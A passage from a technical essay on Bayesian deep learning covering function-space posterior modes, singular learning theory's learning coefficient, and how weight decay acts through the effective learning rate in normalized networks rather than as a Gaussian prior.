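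The advantage disappeared when the test images were noisy or blurred, and at high levels of corruption a single SGD network did better than the Bayesian average. Earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) had reported that the posterior did worse than SGD even on clean images, a result that Izmailov and colleagues attribute largely to data augmentation. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also cites later work that casts doubt on whether the runs explored the full posterior.

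### Taking the mode over functions

If the trouble is that weights are arbitrary labels for functions, we could look for the most probable function instead. Qiu and colleagues derive an objective for this, building on a 1993 proposal by David Wolpert. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The objective, which training would maximize, is

log-likelihood + log p(w) − ½ log det E[JᵀJ],

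where E averages over a chosen distribution of inputs. The last term corrects for stretching. Where a small change in the weights changes the function a lot, the same probability covers a larger range of functions, so the density over functions is lower. The objective therefore prefers weights to which the outputs are insensitive.

Qiu and colleagues compared the function mode with the weight mode on a test problem in which the model matched the process that generated the data. They fitted curves made of 200 sine and cosine waves, with a tanh applied to each weight and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The function mode had a lower test error over a wide range of sample sizes. The weight mode fitted small training sets almost perfectly, including the noise, while the function mode's training error stayed near 0.1.

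The most probable function does not depend on how we label the weights, but it still depends on how we describe the functions. A density over functions requires a way to measure distances between them, which here means choosing the inputs at which to compare them. On the same problem, comparing functions on only a tenth of the input range gave worse results than comparing them on all of it. The choice of output matters too, since the most probable function need not be the same for a classifier's probabilities as for its log-odds, as the coin example shows.

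Symmetry creates a worse problem. If two hidden units have identical weights, then raising one unit's weights slightly and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the function unchanged to first order. The determinant is then zero and the density over functions is infinite, so the objective favours these weights regardless of the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that symmetries under swapping units always produce such points, so almost all neural networks have them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix removes the infinities.

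The determinant also takes too much computation for large networks, since the work grows with the square of the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues approximate it by perturbing the weights at random and penalizing how much the outputs change. The approximation had a lower error than the most probable weights on seven of eight small regression datasets. When they adapted a larger ImageNet-trained network to CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 96.3% to 96.4%, but the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 2.6% to 2.1%.

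The function mode is not always closer to the Bayesian average than the weight mode. In a model made of two bumps with heights of the form e^θ and a Gaussian prior on θ, the function mode was closer when the prior was wide, and the weight mode was closer when the prior was narrow. Both replace a whole distribution with its peak, and a peak in function space can be as unrepresentative as one in weight space.

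### The case for a point estimate

The main argument for using a single weight setting is that it takes much less computation. The sampling runs of Izmailov and colleagues required as much computation as 60 million passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 500 passes for a network trained with SGD. They presented their method as a research tool and explicitly not as a practical alternative.

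A point estimate can also be accurate. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes that averaging and a single model give similar predictions when the posterior is sharply concentrated around the mode. In the product example, suppose we have 100 observations that average 1 instead of a single observation. The weight mode then gives f = 0.995, and the posterior mean is 0.993. Many pairs of a and b multiply to 1, so the weights remain uncertain, but the prediction does not. However, the mode over f is still 0, because the prior density there is infinite and stays infinite when multiplied by a tiny likelihood. So the point estimate is reliable only if the posterior is concentrated and has one peak and no spikes. This is doubtful for large networks. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) suggests that in many of them, several modes shape the uncertainty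 of the predictions.

Qiu and colleagues argue, more pragmatically, that dependence on the parametrization may do little harm in practice, because nobody changes a network's parametrization in the middle of training and engineers have developed architectures and training methods around the standard one. This supports weight decay as a tuned method, but it is not a reason to treat the solution as a summary of beliefs.

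### Whether training reaches the mode

Even a good mode is useful only if training finds it. The penalized loss of a network can have several minima, and gradient descent stops at whichever it reaches first. Extend the product network to three weights, f = abc, with the same standard normal priors and the observation y = 1, but with a noise variance of 0.05. The objective is then

10(1 − abc)² + (a² + b² + c²)/2.

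The penalized loss has a global minimum where all three weights are about 0.98 and f is 0.95. Zero is also a local minimum, because near zero the penalty is quadratic in the weights but the data loss changes only cubically. If the three weights start at the same value below 0.05, gradient descent shrinks them to zero, where the posterior density is about 5,000 times lower than at the mode.

The usual starting weights make this failure unlikely in large networks, but training rarely reaches the mode in these networks anyway. A run may stop before the unconstrained weights have decayed, AdamW has a different minimum, and minibatch noise keeps the weights moving while the learning rate is above zero. That noise also differs from Langevin noise, so SGD with weight decay generally doesn't produce a posterior sample either.

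## How much the prior matters as data accumulate

The prior contributes one factor to the posterior, while every new example contributes another factor of likelihood. The prior should therefore matter less with enough data. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the evidence shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and so how much less the prior matters.

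### The evidence expansion

Up to a factor that does not involve the prior, the evidence is Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) p(w) dw. Take a single weight with loss L(w) = L₀ + w². For large n the exponential is a narrow spike of width about 1/√n, and a smooth prior barely changes across it. So Z ≈ exp(−nL₀) p(0) √(π/n), and

−log Z ≈ nL₀ + ½ log n − log p(0) − ½ log π.

The prior appears only in the third term, which does not grow with n. Making a Gaussian prior ten times wider adds 2.3 to −log Z, whether n is a thousand or a billion.

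Watanabe's expansion has the same shape for much more complicated losses:

−log Z = nL(w\*) + κ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term of constant order.

Here w\* is the best setting of the weights, κ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If the loss curves upward in all d directions, κ = d/2 and m = 1. Neural networks have directions in which the loss stays flat or rises very slowly, and these lower κ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains κ as the rate at which the volume of weights with loss within ε of the best shrinks, roughly as ε^κ. Halving a small tolerance ε therefore requires κ more bits of precision in the weights. A prior that is positive and smooth at w\* changes only the constant term.

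Because the first two terms grow at different rates, the posterior can move abruptly from one region of weights to another. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) describe these jumps, which occur at critical sample sizes, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its κ is 10 lower. It holds more posterior probability until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples. If the prior also favoured that region by a factor of 100, the switch would come at about 9,600 examples.

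All this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. For the line measured only at x = 1, suppose the measurements keep averaging 2. As their number grows, the prediction at x = 3 tends to 4 under the equal prior and to 2.04 under the prior that expects nearly flat lines, so more data at x = 1 does not reduce the gap.

### A valley that crosses itself

The product network f = ab gives the simplest case with κ below d/2. If the true output is 0, the excess loss is a²b², which is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0. These two lines cross at the origin. Give a and b a flat prior on the square from −1 to 1. For a fixed a that is not too small, integrating exp(−na²b²) over b gives √π/(|a|√n), and integrating 1/|a| from about 1/√n up to 1 gives a logarithm. The full calculation yields

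Z ≈ 0.443 (log n + 1.96)/√n,

so −log Z grows as ½ log n − log log n. Hence κ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas an ordinary model with two weights has κ = 1.

A Gaussian prior gives the same growth. Doubling its standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises −log Z by 1.17 at n = 10,000 and by 1.23 at n = 1,000,000, and the increase never exceeds log 4, about 1.39.

As the number of examples n grows, the posterior concentrates at the crossing, but very slowly, because each factor of ten in |a| between 1/√n and 1 contributes about the same probability. The square where |a| and |b| are both below 0.1 holds 1% of the prior, but 18% of the posterior at ten thousand examples, 42% at a million and 69% at a trillion.

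### A prior that vanishes at the best weights

Now return to one weight with excess loss w², and let the prior density be proportional to |w|^k on the interval from −1 to 1. Substituting t = w√n gives

Z = C n^(−(k+1)/2),

where C tends to a constant that depends only on k. So κ = (k + 1)/2. A flat prior (k = 0) gives the usual 1/2, but k = 2 gives 3/2, as many as three ordinary weights would. The cost in −log Z relative to the flat prior is 8.8 at n = 10,000 and 13.4 at a million, and it keeps growing. The posterior still closes in on w = 0, but its average excess loss is 3/(2n) instead of 1/(2n).

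Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, gives the coefficient as (k + 1)/(2r) when the excess loss behaves like w^(2r). According to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), priors that vanish at a model's singular points can raise κ above d/2. The prior's influence therefore fades as data accumulate only if the prior gives the best weights nonzero density.

The formula also holds for k between −1 and 0, where the density is infinite at the optimum and κ is below 1/2. Such a density can arise from a flat prior on the weights. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is the truth, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to u², where u = w⁸. A flat prior on w gives u a density proportional to u^(−7/8), so κ = 1/16. If f₁ is the truth, κ = 1/2.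 The flat prior therefore favours the lookup table, and a low κ need not mean that a function is simple in any other sense.

The crossing valley works the same way. In terms of f = ab, the loss is f² and the flat prior on a and b becomes the density −½ log|f|, which diverges slowly at zero and so produces the extra log n. The learning coefficient thus reflects how densely the prior over functions covers the neighbourhood of the best function. The architecture mostly determines this coverage, because any smooth positive prior on the weights gives the same κ.

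### Fixed weight decay

Add weight decay to the crossing valley, with λ held fixed, so that the exponent contains

a²b² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

Weight decay removes the valley and leaves the origin as the only minimum, with the loss curving upward in both directions. For large n the integral is therefore Gaussian, Z ≈ π/(2λn), so the learning coefficient κ rises to 1, and m = 1.

This dominates when n is larger than about 1/λ², which is 4 million examples for λ = 0.0005. −log Z grows by 0.65 per unit of log n at 40,000 examples, 0.82 at 4 million and 0.99 at 400 million, so the change is easy to miss on a small dataset.

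The Bayesian conversion instead sets λ = 1/(nσ²). The decay term in the exponent, nλ(a² + b²)/2, then becomes (a² + b²)/(2σ²), which does not depend on n. It contributes only a fixed, smooth, positive factor, so κ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the first result.

The fitted function shows the same difference. If the true output is 1 and the loss is (1 − ab)², fixed decay gives f = 1 − λ/2 however much data there is. Setting λ = 1/(nσ²) instead gives f = 1 − 1/(2nσ²), which tends to 1 as n grows. Fixed weight decay therefore amounts to a change in the loss, since the effect of a true prior would fade as data accumulate.

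### The Gaussian around trained weights

Researchers also want κ for a particular trained network, and computing it exactly is out of reach for most architectures. The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained weights w\* and samples nearby weights from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nL(w)/log n − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The estimate of κ is the average of L(w) − L(w\*) over the samples, divided by the sampling temperature T, which is (log n)/n when applied to the mean loss. This works because the average excess loss at a low temperature is about κT. The method adapts *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which estimates the evidence from the average loss at a raised temperature. For 50,000 examples, T is about 11 times the exact Bayesian value of 1/n.

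The second term in the exponent has the form of a Gaussian prior with variance 1/γ, and papers often call it one. It keeps the sampler near w\*, in place of a hard boundary. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call it a "soft localisation constraint" and treat γ as a hyperparameter. It could not express a belief held before the data, because its centre is the result of training on them. A good measurement should also not depend on it. For one weight with excess loss w² and 50,000 examples, the true local κ is 0.5. The estimator gives 0.495 with γ = 100 but 0.24 with γ = 10,000, because the term then confines the weight more tightly than the loss does. If γ is too small, the sampler may move to a different solution. Lau and colleagues prove that the method estimates the coefficient of the Gaussian-weighted integral,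 and conjecture that this equals the local κ under suitable conditions on γ.

The estimates of κ agreed with known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true κ for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, so only comparisons between runs are informative. Higher learning rates, smaller batches, more momentum and stronger L2 penalties all lowered the estimate.

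### Whether the limit describes real networks

The expansion holds the network fixed as n grows, but real networks have many weights relative to their training data, so a term that is constant in n may be very large. If the data constrain all d weights, doubling σ adds up to d log 2 to −log Z, or about 693,000 for a million weights. Quadrupling the dataset also adds d log 2, through the (d/2) log n term. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls Watanabe's theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite n.

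The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but argues that realistic networks never reach the regime it describes. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for the approximation to hold grows exponentially with the number of weights. The theorem also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. Any small imperfection in the architecture or the data that curves the valley has the same effect as the decay term in the third integral, and κ returns to its ordinary value once n is large enough.

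The post's first example is networks that learn addition modulo a number. A physics-style calculation for wide networks predicts that the leading part of −log Z is proportional to the number of hidden units. The coefficient is an integral over the distribution of their weights, and there is no reason for it to be a rational number, as κ must be. The second example approximates a weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. Singular learning theory gives a formula if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. But in trained networks the values decline smoothly, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th. The 1,000th and 1,001st then differ by only 0.04%, so there is no gap that separates the two groups.

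The success with deep linear networks does not remove this objection, because in those tests the target was another network of the same kind and the flat directions were exactly flat. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one of the theory's main assumptions is reasonable on real data. But the objection is weaker against the estimator than against the theorem. According to the post, the measured quantity is useful as a kind of heat capacity even where it does not equal Watanabe's κ.

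It is also unclear whether gradient training favours the points that dominate the Bayesian integral. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* sees why SGD would find broad basins but no mechanism that would draw it to places where valleys cross. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives a candidate mechanism for Langevin noise. Suppose the loss is a²b² and the weights start at b = 0 with a away from zero. Random motion in b makes the loss push a toward zero, because the valley is wider there. In the limit of small learning rates, the average push on a is proportional to −1/a, which is strong enough that a reaches the crossing at a = 0 and stays there.

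Larsson also adds weight decay, keeping its strength fixed relative to the noise while the weight of the loss grows. The limiting distribution then changes only by a Gaussian factor, as with λ = 1/(nσ²) in the third integral. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limit, and the derivation does not cover ReLU networks or the uneven noise of real minibatches.

### SGD as a tempered posterior

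Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, treat SGD itself, late in training, as diffusion through a porous material. The pores are the regions of low loss, and κ sets how their volume scales. A second number, the spectral dimension s, measures how quickly the moving weights explore that volume. Within a region where κ is roughly constant, the long-run distribution of SGD, if one exists, is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where

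D = ξ^(2 − 2κ/s)

and ξ is the distance scale at which one averages over local detail. D therefore plays the part of the temperature, and exact Bayesian inference would need D = 1/n. Since D depends on κ and s, the temperature can differ between regions according to how accessible they are to SGD.

The formula has no term for a prior. To obtain the Bayesian posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker raise SGD's distribution to the power nD, which recovers the likelihood, and then multiply by a prior that they describe as an arbitrary choice. The result relates SGD to the likelihood but does not show which prior, if any, SGD implements. Accessibility cannot be the prior because it depends on the optimizer and, through κ, on the data.

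To test the correspondence, they trained 500 copies of a small ReLU network on 512 points forming two interlocking crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) of 0.009.

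The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ξ = 0.5 was chosen by comparing the theory with the SGD runs, and the posterior sampler was started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and κ. The direction of the accessibility effect also depends on this fitted value. At ξ = 0.5 the formula assigns higher temperatures to regions with larger κ, while for ξ above 1 it assigns them lower ones.

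The assumption that the weights reach a long-run distribution is also doubtful for large networks. The measured distance the weights travelled grew as a power of time, with an exponent of 0.33 for a language model of a million weights and 0.004 for a fine-tuned ResNet18, compared with 0.5 for free diffusion. At 0.004, doubling the distance takes about 2²⁵⁰ times as many steps, so no real run could spread over its region. The theory also assumes large batches and does not cover Adam.

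## What normalization layers do to weight decay

In an image classifier with batch normalization, nearly all the weights feed a normalization layer, so the lengths of those weight vectors do not affect the output. Weight decay on them therefore does not correspond to a Gaussian prior, but it usually still improves the trained network by changing how fast the weight vectors rotate during training.

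### Two consequences of scale invariance

Let w be a group of scale-invariant weights, and hold all other parameters fixed. Then

L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0.

Batch normalization gives this property to each unit's weight vector separately, while layer normalization, which normalizes across all the units of a layer, gives it only to the layer's weight matrix as a whole.

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives w · ∇L(w) = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because a small move along w changes only their length. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives

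∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c,

so weights that are twice as long have gradients half as large. Differentiating once more shows that the curvature falls by a factor of c².

The two-weight loss L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²), an example from *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020), shows both effects. At (1, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). At (10, 10) the loss is still 0.5, but the gradient is (0.05, −0.05).

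### Why the posterior mode does not exist

A Gaussian prior adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to this loss. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) proves that the sum has no local minimum. Multiplying any nonzero w by a number k slightly below 1 leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies the penalty by k², so there is always a better point arbitrarily close to w. Shrinking w never reaches a minimum, because the loss is undefined at w = 0, where the normalization layer would have to divide zero by zero.

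In the two-weight example, the penalized loss at (0, y) is λy²/2, which approaches zero as y does. But the loss is undefined at (0, 0), so it has no minimum. The proof needs only one scale-invariant group of weights, so a single normalization layer is enough to leave a network without a MAP estimate. A classifier still has a posterior, because the likelihood cannot exceed 1 and the Gaussian prior has a finite integral.

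Antorán and colleagues came across the problem in the linearised Laplace method, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights and computes error bars from that. The length of scale-invariant weights after training is arbitrary and should not affect the error bars, but it did when all parameters shared one prior variance. The dependence disappeared when they gave each normalized group its own variance and chose the variances by maximizing the evidence. If the trained weights are k times longer, the best variance for their group is k² times larger, and the two changes cancel in the error bars. This works because the variance adjusts to whatever length training produced, which also means that it cannot express a belief about that length.

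### How the length settles

Since the gradient g is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length after a gradient step without decay:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Every gradient step therefore lengthens the weights, whatever the data. Decay shortens them by a factor of 1 − ηλ. Let G² be the average squared size of the minibatch gradient when the weights have length 1, so that at length ‖w‖ the average is G²/‖w‖². One step then changes the squared length, on average, from ‖w‖² to

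(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖².

For small ηλ, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step and the gradient adds η²G²/‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ).

If G stays constant, the weights' length returns to this value after a disturbance, because shorter weights have larger gradients and grow, while longer weights lose more to decay and shrink.

The direction of the weights is all that matters for the output. A perpendicular step of length η‖g‖ turns w by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖, which is on average (η/‖w‖²)G, and this is why η/‖w‖² is called the effective learning rate. At the balance point it equals

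η/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)/G.

Quadrupling λ divides the weights' length by √2 and doubles the effective learning rate. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the weights settle at length 3.16 and the effective learning rate is 0.01. With λ = 0.002, the length is 2.24 and the effective learning rate is 0.02. The weights turn by √(2ηλ) radians per step, so the angle rises from 0.57 to 1.15 degrees.

Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nλ), quadrupling λ would halve the typical length of the weights, and the learning rate would not affect it. With normalization layers, however, a learning rate ten times higher makes the weights 1.78 times longer. A smaller batch also makes them longer, because its noisier gradients raise G.

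### Evidence from image classifiers

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017), to which this argument goes back, concluded that the penalty has no regularizing effect in normalized networks and instead sets the effective learning rate. Without decay, the weights can keep growing and the effective learning rate falls toward zero. In tests on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional layers and batch normalization, the best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to λ, as the balance predicts if only the effective learning rate √(ηλ) matters. (The paper prints this rate as √(η/λ), but its formula for the weight length gives √(ηλ).) When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ had almost no effect except at large values.

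A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening on the length of the weights. In one experiment, they trained a 32-layer residual network with SGD on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.5% to 86.6% in the network without batch normalization, and from 86.1% to 90.7% in the network with it. This is puzzling under the Gaussian reading, because decay helped more in the network where it could not constrain the function.

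Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, where decay raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. They trained a network without decay, and after each pass through the data they rescaled each layer's weights to the length that layer had at the same point in a run with decay. Rescaling does not change any prediction, so it transferred only the effective learning rate. The rescaled network recovered almost all of the accuracy gain, and adding ordinary decay to the unnormalized output layer recovered the rest. The researchers suggest that a higher effective learning rate helps because it strengthens the regularizing effect of minibatch noise.

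Li and colleagues worked out how the length of the weights approaches equilibrium. In their continuous-time version of the update, ‖w‖² and η appear only through the ratio ‖w‖²/η, so starting with a higher learning rate is equivalent to starting with shorter weights. The square of this ratio approaches its final value in about 1/(4ηλ) steps. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 5,000 steps, or about 13 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

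If η drops by a factor of 10, the effective learning rate therefore drops by the same factor at once. It then climbs back as the weights slowly shorten, until it is only 3.2 times lower than before the cut. This recovery takes ten times as long as the first approach to balance, 50,000 steps in the example, so many training runs end before it is complete. Li and colleagues call the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. In their experiments, after a long enough phase at constant ηλ, the functions the network computed also reached an equilibrium that did not depend on earlier phases. This raises the separate question of how the weight directions are distributed in the long run.

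The penalized loss is also a poor predictor of test error. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with small and large initial learning rates and the same λ. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalized loss, but the large learning rate gave a lower test error. They object, however, that the effective learning rate describes training exactly only in scale-invariant networks. They propose instead that decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss, and with it the minibatch noise, from vanishing. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. In both accounts, the benefit comes from the training dynamics, and in the paper's tests on a larger image dataset, the test error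 again depended mainly on the product ηλ.

### Rotation under AdamW

Because Adam rescales its gradients, the length of its steps does not depend on the length of the weights. The angle per step is then proportional to η/‖w‖, which takes over the role of the effective learning rate. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the balance for several optimizers by treating the gradients as pure noise. For AdamW, each weight settles at the variance η/(2λ) given earlier, so a vector of C weights has length √(ηC/(2λ)). It turns by an angle per step of

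√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)),

where β is the momentum coefficient, usually 0.9. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 the angle is about 0.19 degrees. Quadrupling λ halves the length here and again doubles the effective learning rate. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the length approaches its balance exponentially when the learning rate is constant. The time constant for the squared length is 1/(2ηλ), which is 5,000 steps in this example.

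The formula for the angle contains no gradient, so every unit turns at the same average rate. If Adam uses an L2 penalty in the loss instead of decoupled weight decay, the angle depends on gradient size, and some units turn much faster than others. Kosson and colleagues show that this imbalance accounts for part of AdamW's advantage. It helps explain why the L2 penalty did worse in earlier comparisons even though it has the correct fixed point for a Gaussian prior. Scale-invariant weights have no such fixed point, and the two methods differ in how evenly they turn the units.

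Kosson and colleagues also modified optimizers to set the angle directly, which gave the benefits of decay and greatly reduced the need to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) similarly finds that fixing the length of the weight matrices produces steady rotation from the first step, while decay reaches it only after an initial period.

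### Language models

Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant. Each block adds a normalized branch to an unnormalized copy of its input, so rescaling the input changes the relative size of the two. Even so, the effective learning rate describes the effect of weight decay on their training loss very well.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 reached a lower training loss than a run without decay. The gap between training loss and loss on new text was close to zero even without decay, so there was no overfitting for a prior to prevent. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate at each step so that η/‖w‖ matched its value in the decayed runs. This reproduced the whole loss curve in 32-bit precision. In the 16-bit format that is standard for language models, the matched runs diverged midway, so decay still helps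 keep low-precision training stable.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how close such matches are. The loss in a run with λ = 0 and an adjusted learning rate differed from the loss in a run with λ = 0.1 by 0.0048 on average. Changing only the random starting weights in one of their standard models gives a difference of 0.011. They also set the learning rate and weight length to different values with the same ratio, and the mean difference was below 0.005 in all 26 comparisons.

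Exact scale invariance cannot be the reason for this precision. Most networks multiply the output of each normalization by trainable factors called gains. Holding the gains constant makes a Transformer more scale-invariant, yet in these experiments it raised the mismatch from 0.0052 to 0.0184. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause.

If weight decay acts through the effective learning rate, engineers can improve it by considering the length of the weights. Under AdamW the balanced length is proportional to √(η/λ), so it keeps falling as the schedule lowers η. The same holds for Muon, whose steps also have a fixed size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) multiplies λ by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, which cancels η and holds the length roughly constant. In a 932-million-weight model trained with Muon, this matched the standard method's best loss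 in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

The change also removes what is left of the prior. For a single weight with loss (a/2)(w − c)², training with constant decay converges to ac/(a + λ), the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior. Apte proves that SGD with the scaled decay converges to c, the minimum without any penalty, if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough. The method that trained faster therefore does not favor small weights in this limit.

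Most of this evidence concerns the loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained with larger decay improved more when trained further on specific tasks, and that decay reduced overfitting. Two runs with the same loss curve could still differ in these ways, so matching the loss does not show that decay and a learning-rate schedule produce the same model.

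### When the balance fails

The balance holds only if the gradients stay large enough to offset the decay. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradients nearly vanish, decay keeps shortening the weights, and the curvature grows as 1/‖w‖² until the steps overshoot. Li and colleagues observed this in a residual network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the full gradient. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there, and the loss swung between zero and high values.

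Overshooting caused by weight decay can improve test accuracy in networks with normalization layers. Gradient descent on a scale-invariant loss is stable while the effective learning rate times the largest curvature, measured at unit weight length, is below 2. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) prove under certain conditions that weight decay drives the weights to this boundary, where they oscillate around the set of minima and drift toward flatter ones. In an 11-layer image classifier, full-batch gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy after about 680 steps. Test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0% over the next 47,000 steps, then reached 84.3% after training became unstable. Removing either batch normalization or weight decay eliminated the effect.

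For linear regression with batch normalization, the drift provably leads to the linear model with the smallest weights. A tiny Gaussian penalty selects the same model in ordinary linear regression. But the drift comes from the finite size of the steps, whereas the effect of a Gaussian prior does not depend on step size.

Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, show that even a balance can be unstable. They derive an exact rule for SGD. Let Φ be the effective learning rate divided by 1 − ηλ, and let ḡ be the gradient at unit length. With constant η and λ, one step changes Φ to

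BΦ/(1 + Φ²‖ḡ‖²), where B = 1/(1 − ηλ)².

Φ stays the same when Φ‖ḡ‖ = √(B − 1), which is close to the angle √(2ηλ) found above. In a noise-free regression model where the gradient depends on the direction of the weights, small deviations from this balance point grow by a factor of √(1 + ηλ(1 − ηλ)) per step. For ηλ = 0.00005, a deviation takes 40,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, but for ηλ = 0.025, used in some of the network experiments, it takes only 83. This growth did not appear in the earlier calculation because G was held constant there.

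*Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) connects the shrinking length to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. If ρ is the curvature at unit length, steps become unstable once ‖w‖ falls below √(ηρ/2). Under SGD, the balanced length is itself below this threshold when ηλ exceeds 2G²/ρ². In the paper's experiments, stronger decay produced more spikes in a Transformer with 187 million weights and in a 50-layer residual network. Small networks without normalization did not spike in a similar test. Turning off decay in the Transformer's feed-forward blocks led to fewer spikes and a lower loss. A Gaussian prior that is too narrow would worsen the fit but would not cause such jumps.

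### Parameters that keep an ordinary penalty

No normalization follows the output layer, so scaling its weights scales a classifier's log-odds and changes how confident its predictions are. If we hold the other parameters fixed, the penalized loss does have a minimum in these weights. Under SGD, the correspondence with a prior variance of 1/(nλ) still applies to them.

Normalization layers also have trainable parameters, usually a gain and a shift (a bias added afterwards) for each unit. With ReLU activations, multiplying all of a layer's gains and shifts by the same positive constant multiplies the layer's output by that constant, and the next normalization layer cancels it. Van Laarhoven concluded that decay is a real penalty only on the gains of the last normalized layer. That conclusion does not hold in networks with residual connections, which add the scaled output to an unscaled one.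 In a Transformer, the network's output depends to some extent on the scale of the gains, the output layer and the embeddings, which turn words into vectors, so decay on them can act as a penalty as well as change the effective learning rate.

Engineers often exempt biases and normalization parameters from decay, so the output layer is the main place where decay can act as a Gaussian prior. Zhang and colleagues switched decay on and off separately for the output layer and the normalized layers of a CIFAR-100 network. Decay on the output layer barely changed accuracy, while decay on the normalized layers accounted for most of the improvement.

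## The posterior over weight directions in normalized networks

A classifier with a Gaussian prior on its scale-invariant weights has a posterior, although that posterior has no mode. We can work out exactly what the prior contributes to it and compare the result with the distribution of weights that SGD with weight decay produces.

### Separating length from direction

Write the scale-invariant weights as w = ru, where r is their length and u is the weight direction, a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A small patch of directions covers an area proportional to r^(d−1) at length r, so under a Gaussian prior with variance σ² the joint density of r and u is proportional to

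r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2σ²).

The direction u does not appear in this formula, so the prior makes all directions equally probable. The likelihood exp(−nL(w)) equals exp(−nL(u)), because length has no effect on the loss. The posterior is therefore

p(r, u | data) ∝ r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2σ²) · exp(−nL(u)).

The length and the direction are independent in the posterior. The length keeps its prior distribution however much data there is, and the direction's posterior is proportional to the likelihood times a uniform prior on the sphere. Predictions depend only on the direction, so they don't depend on σ.

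If the two-weight loss L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²) from the discussion of normalization layers is the mean loss on n = 10 examples, the average loss under the posterior is 0.053 for every σ. Only the average length of the weights changes, from 1.25 at σ = 1 to 12.5 at σ = 10. The evidence is also the same for every σ, because it is the average of exp(−nL(u)) over random directions u, which is 0.18 here. MacKay's method of choosing σ by maximizing the evidence therefore cannot select a value in this case.

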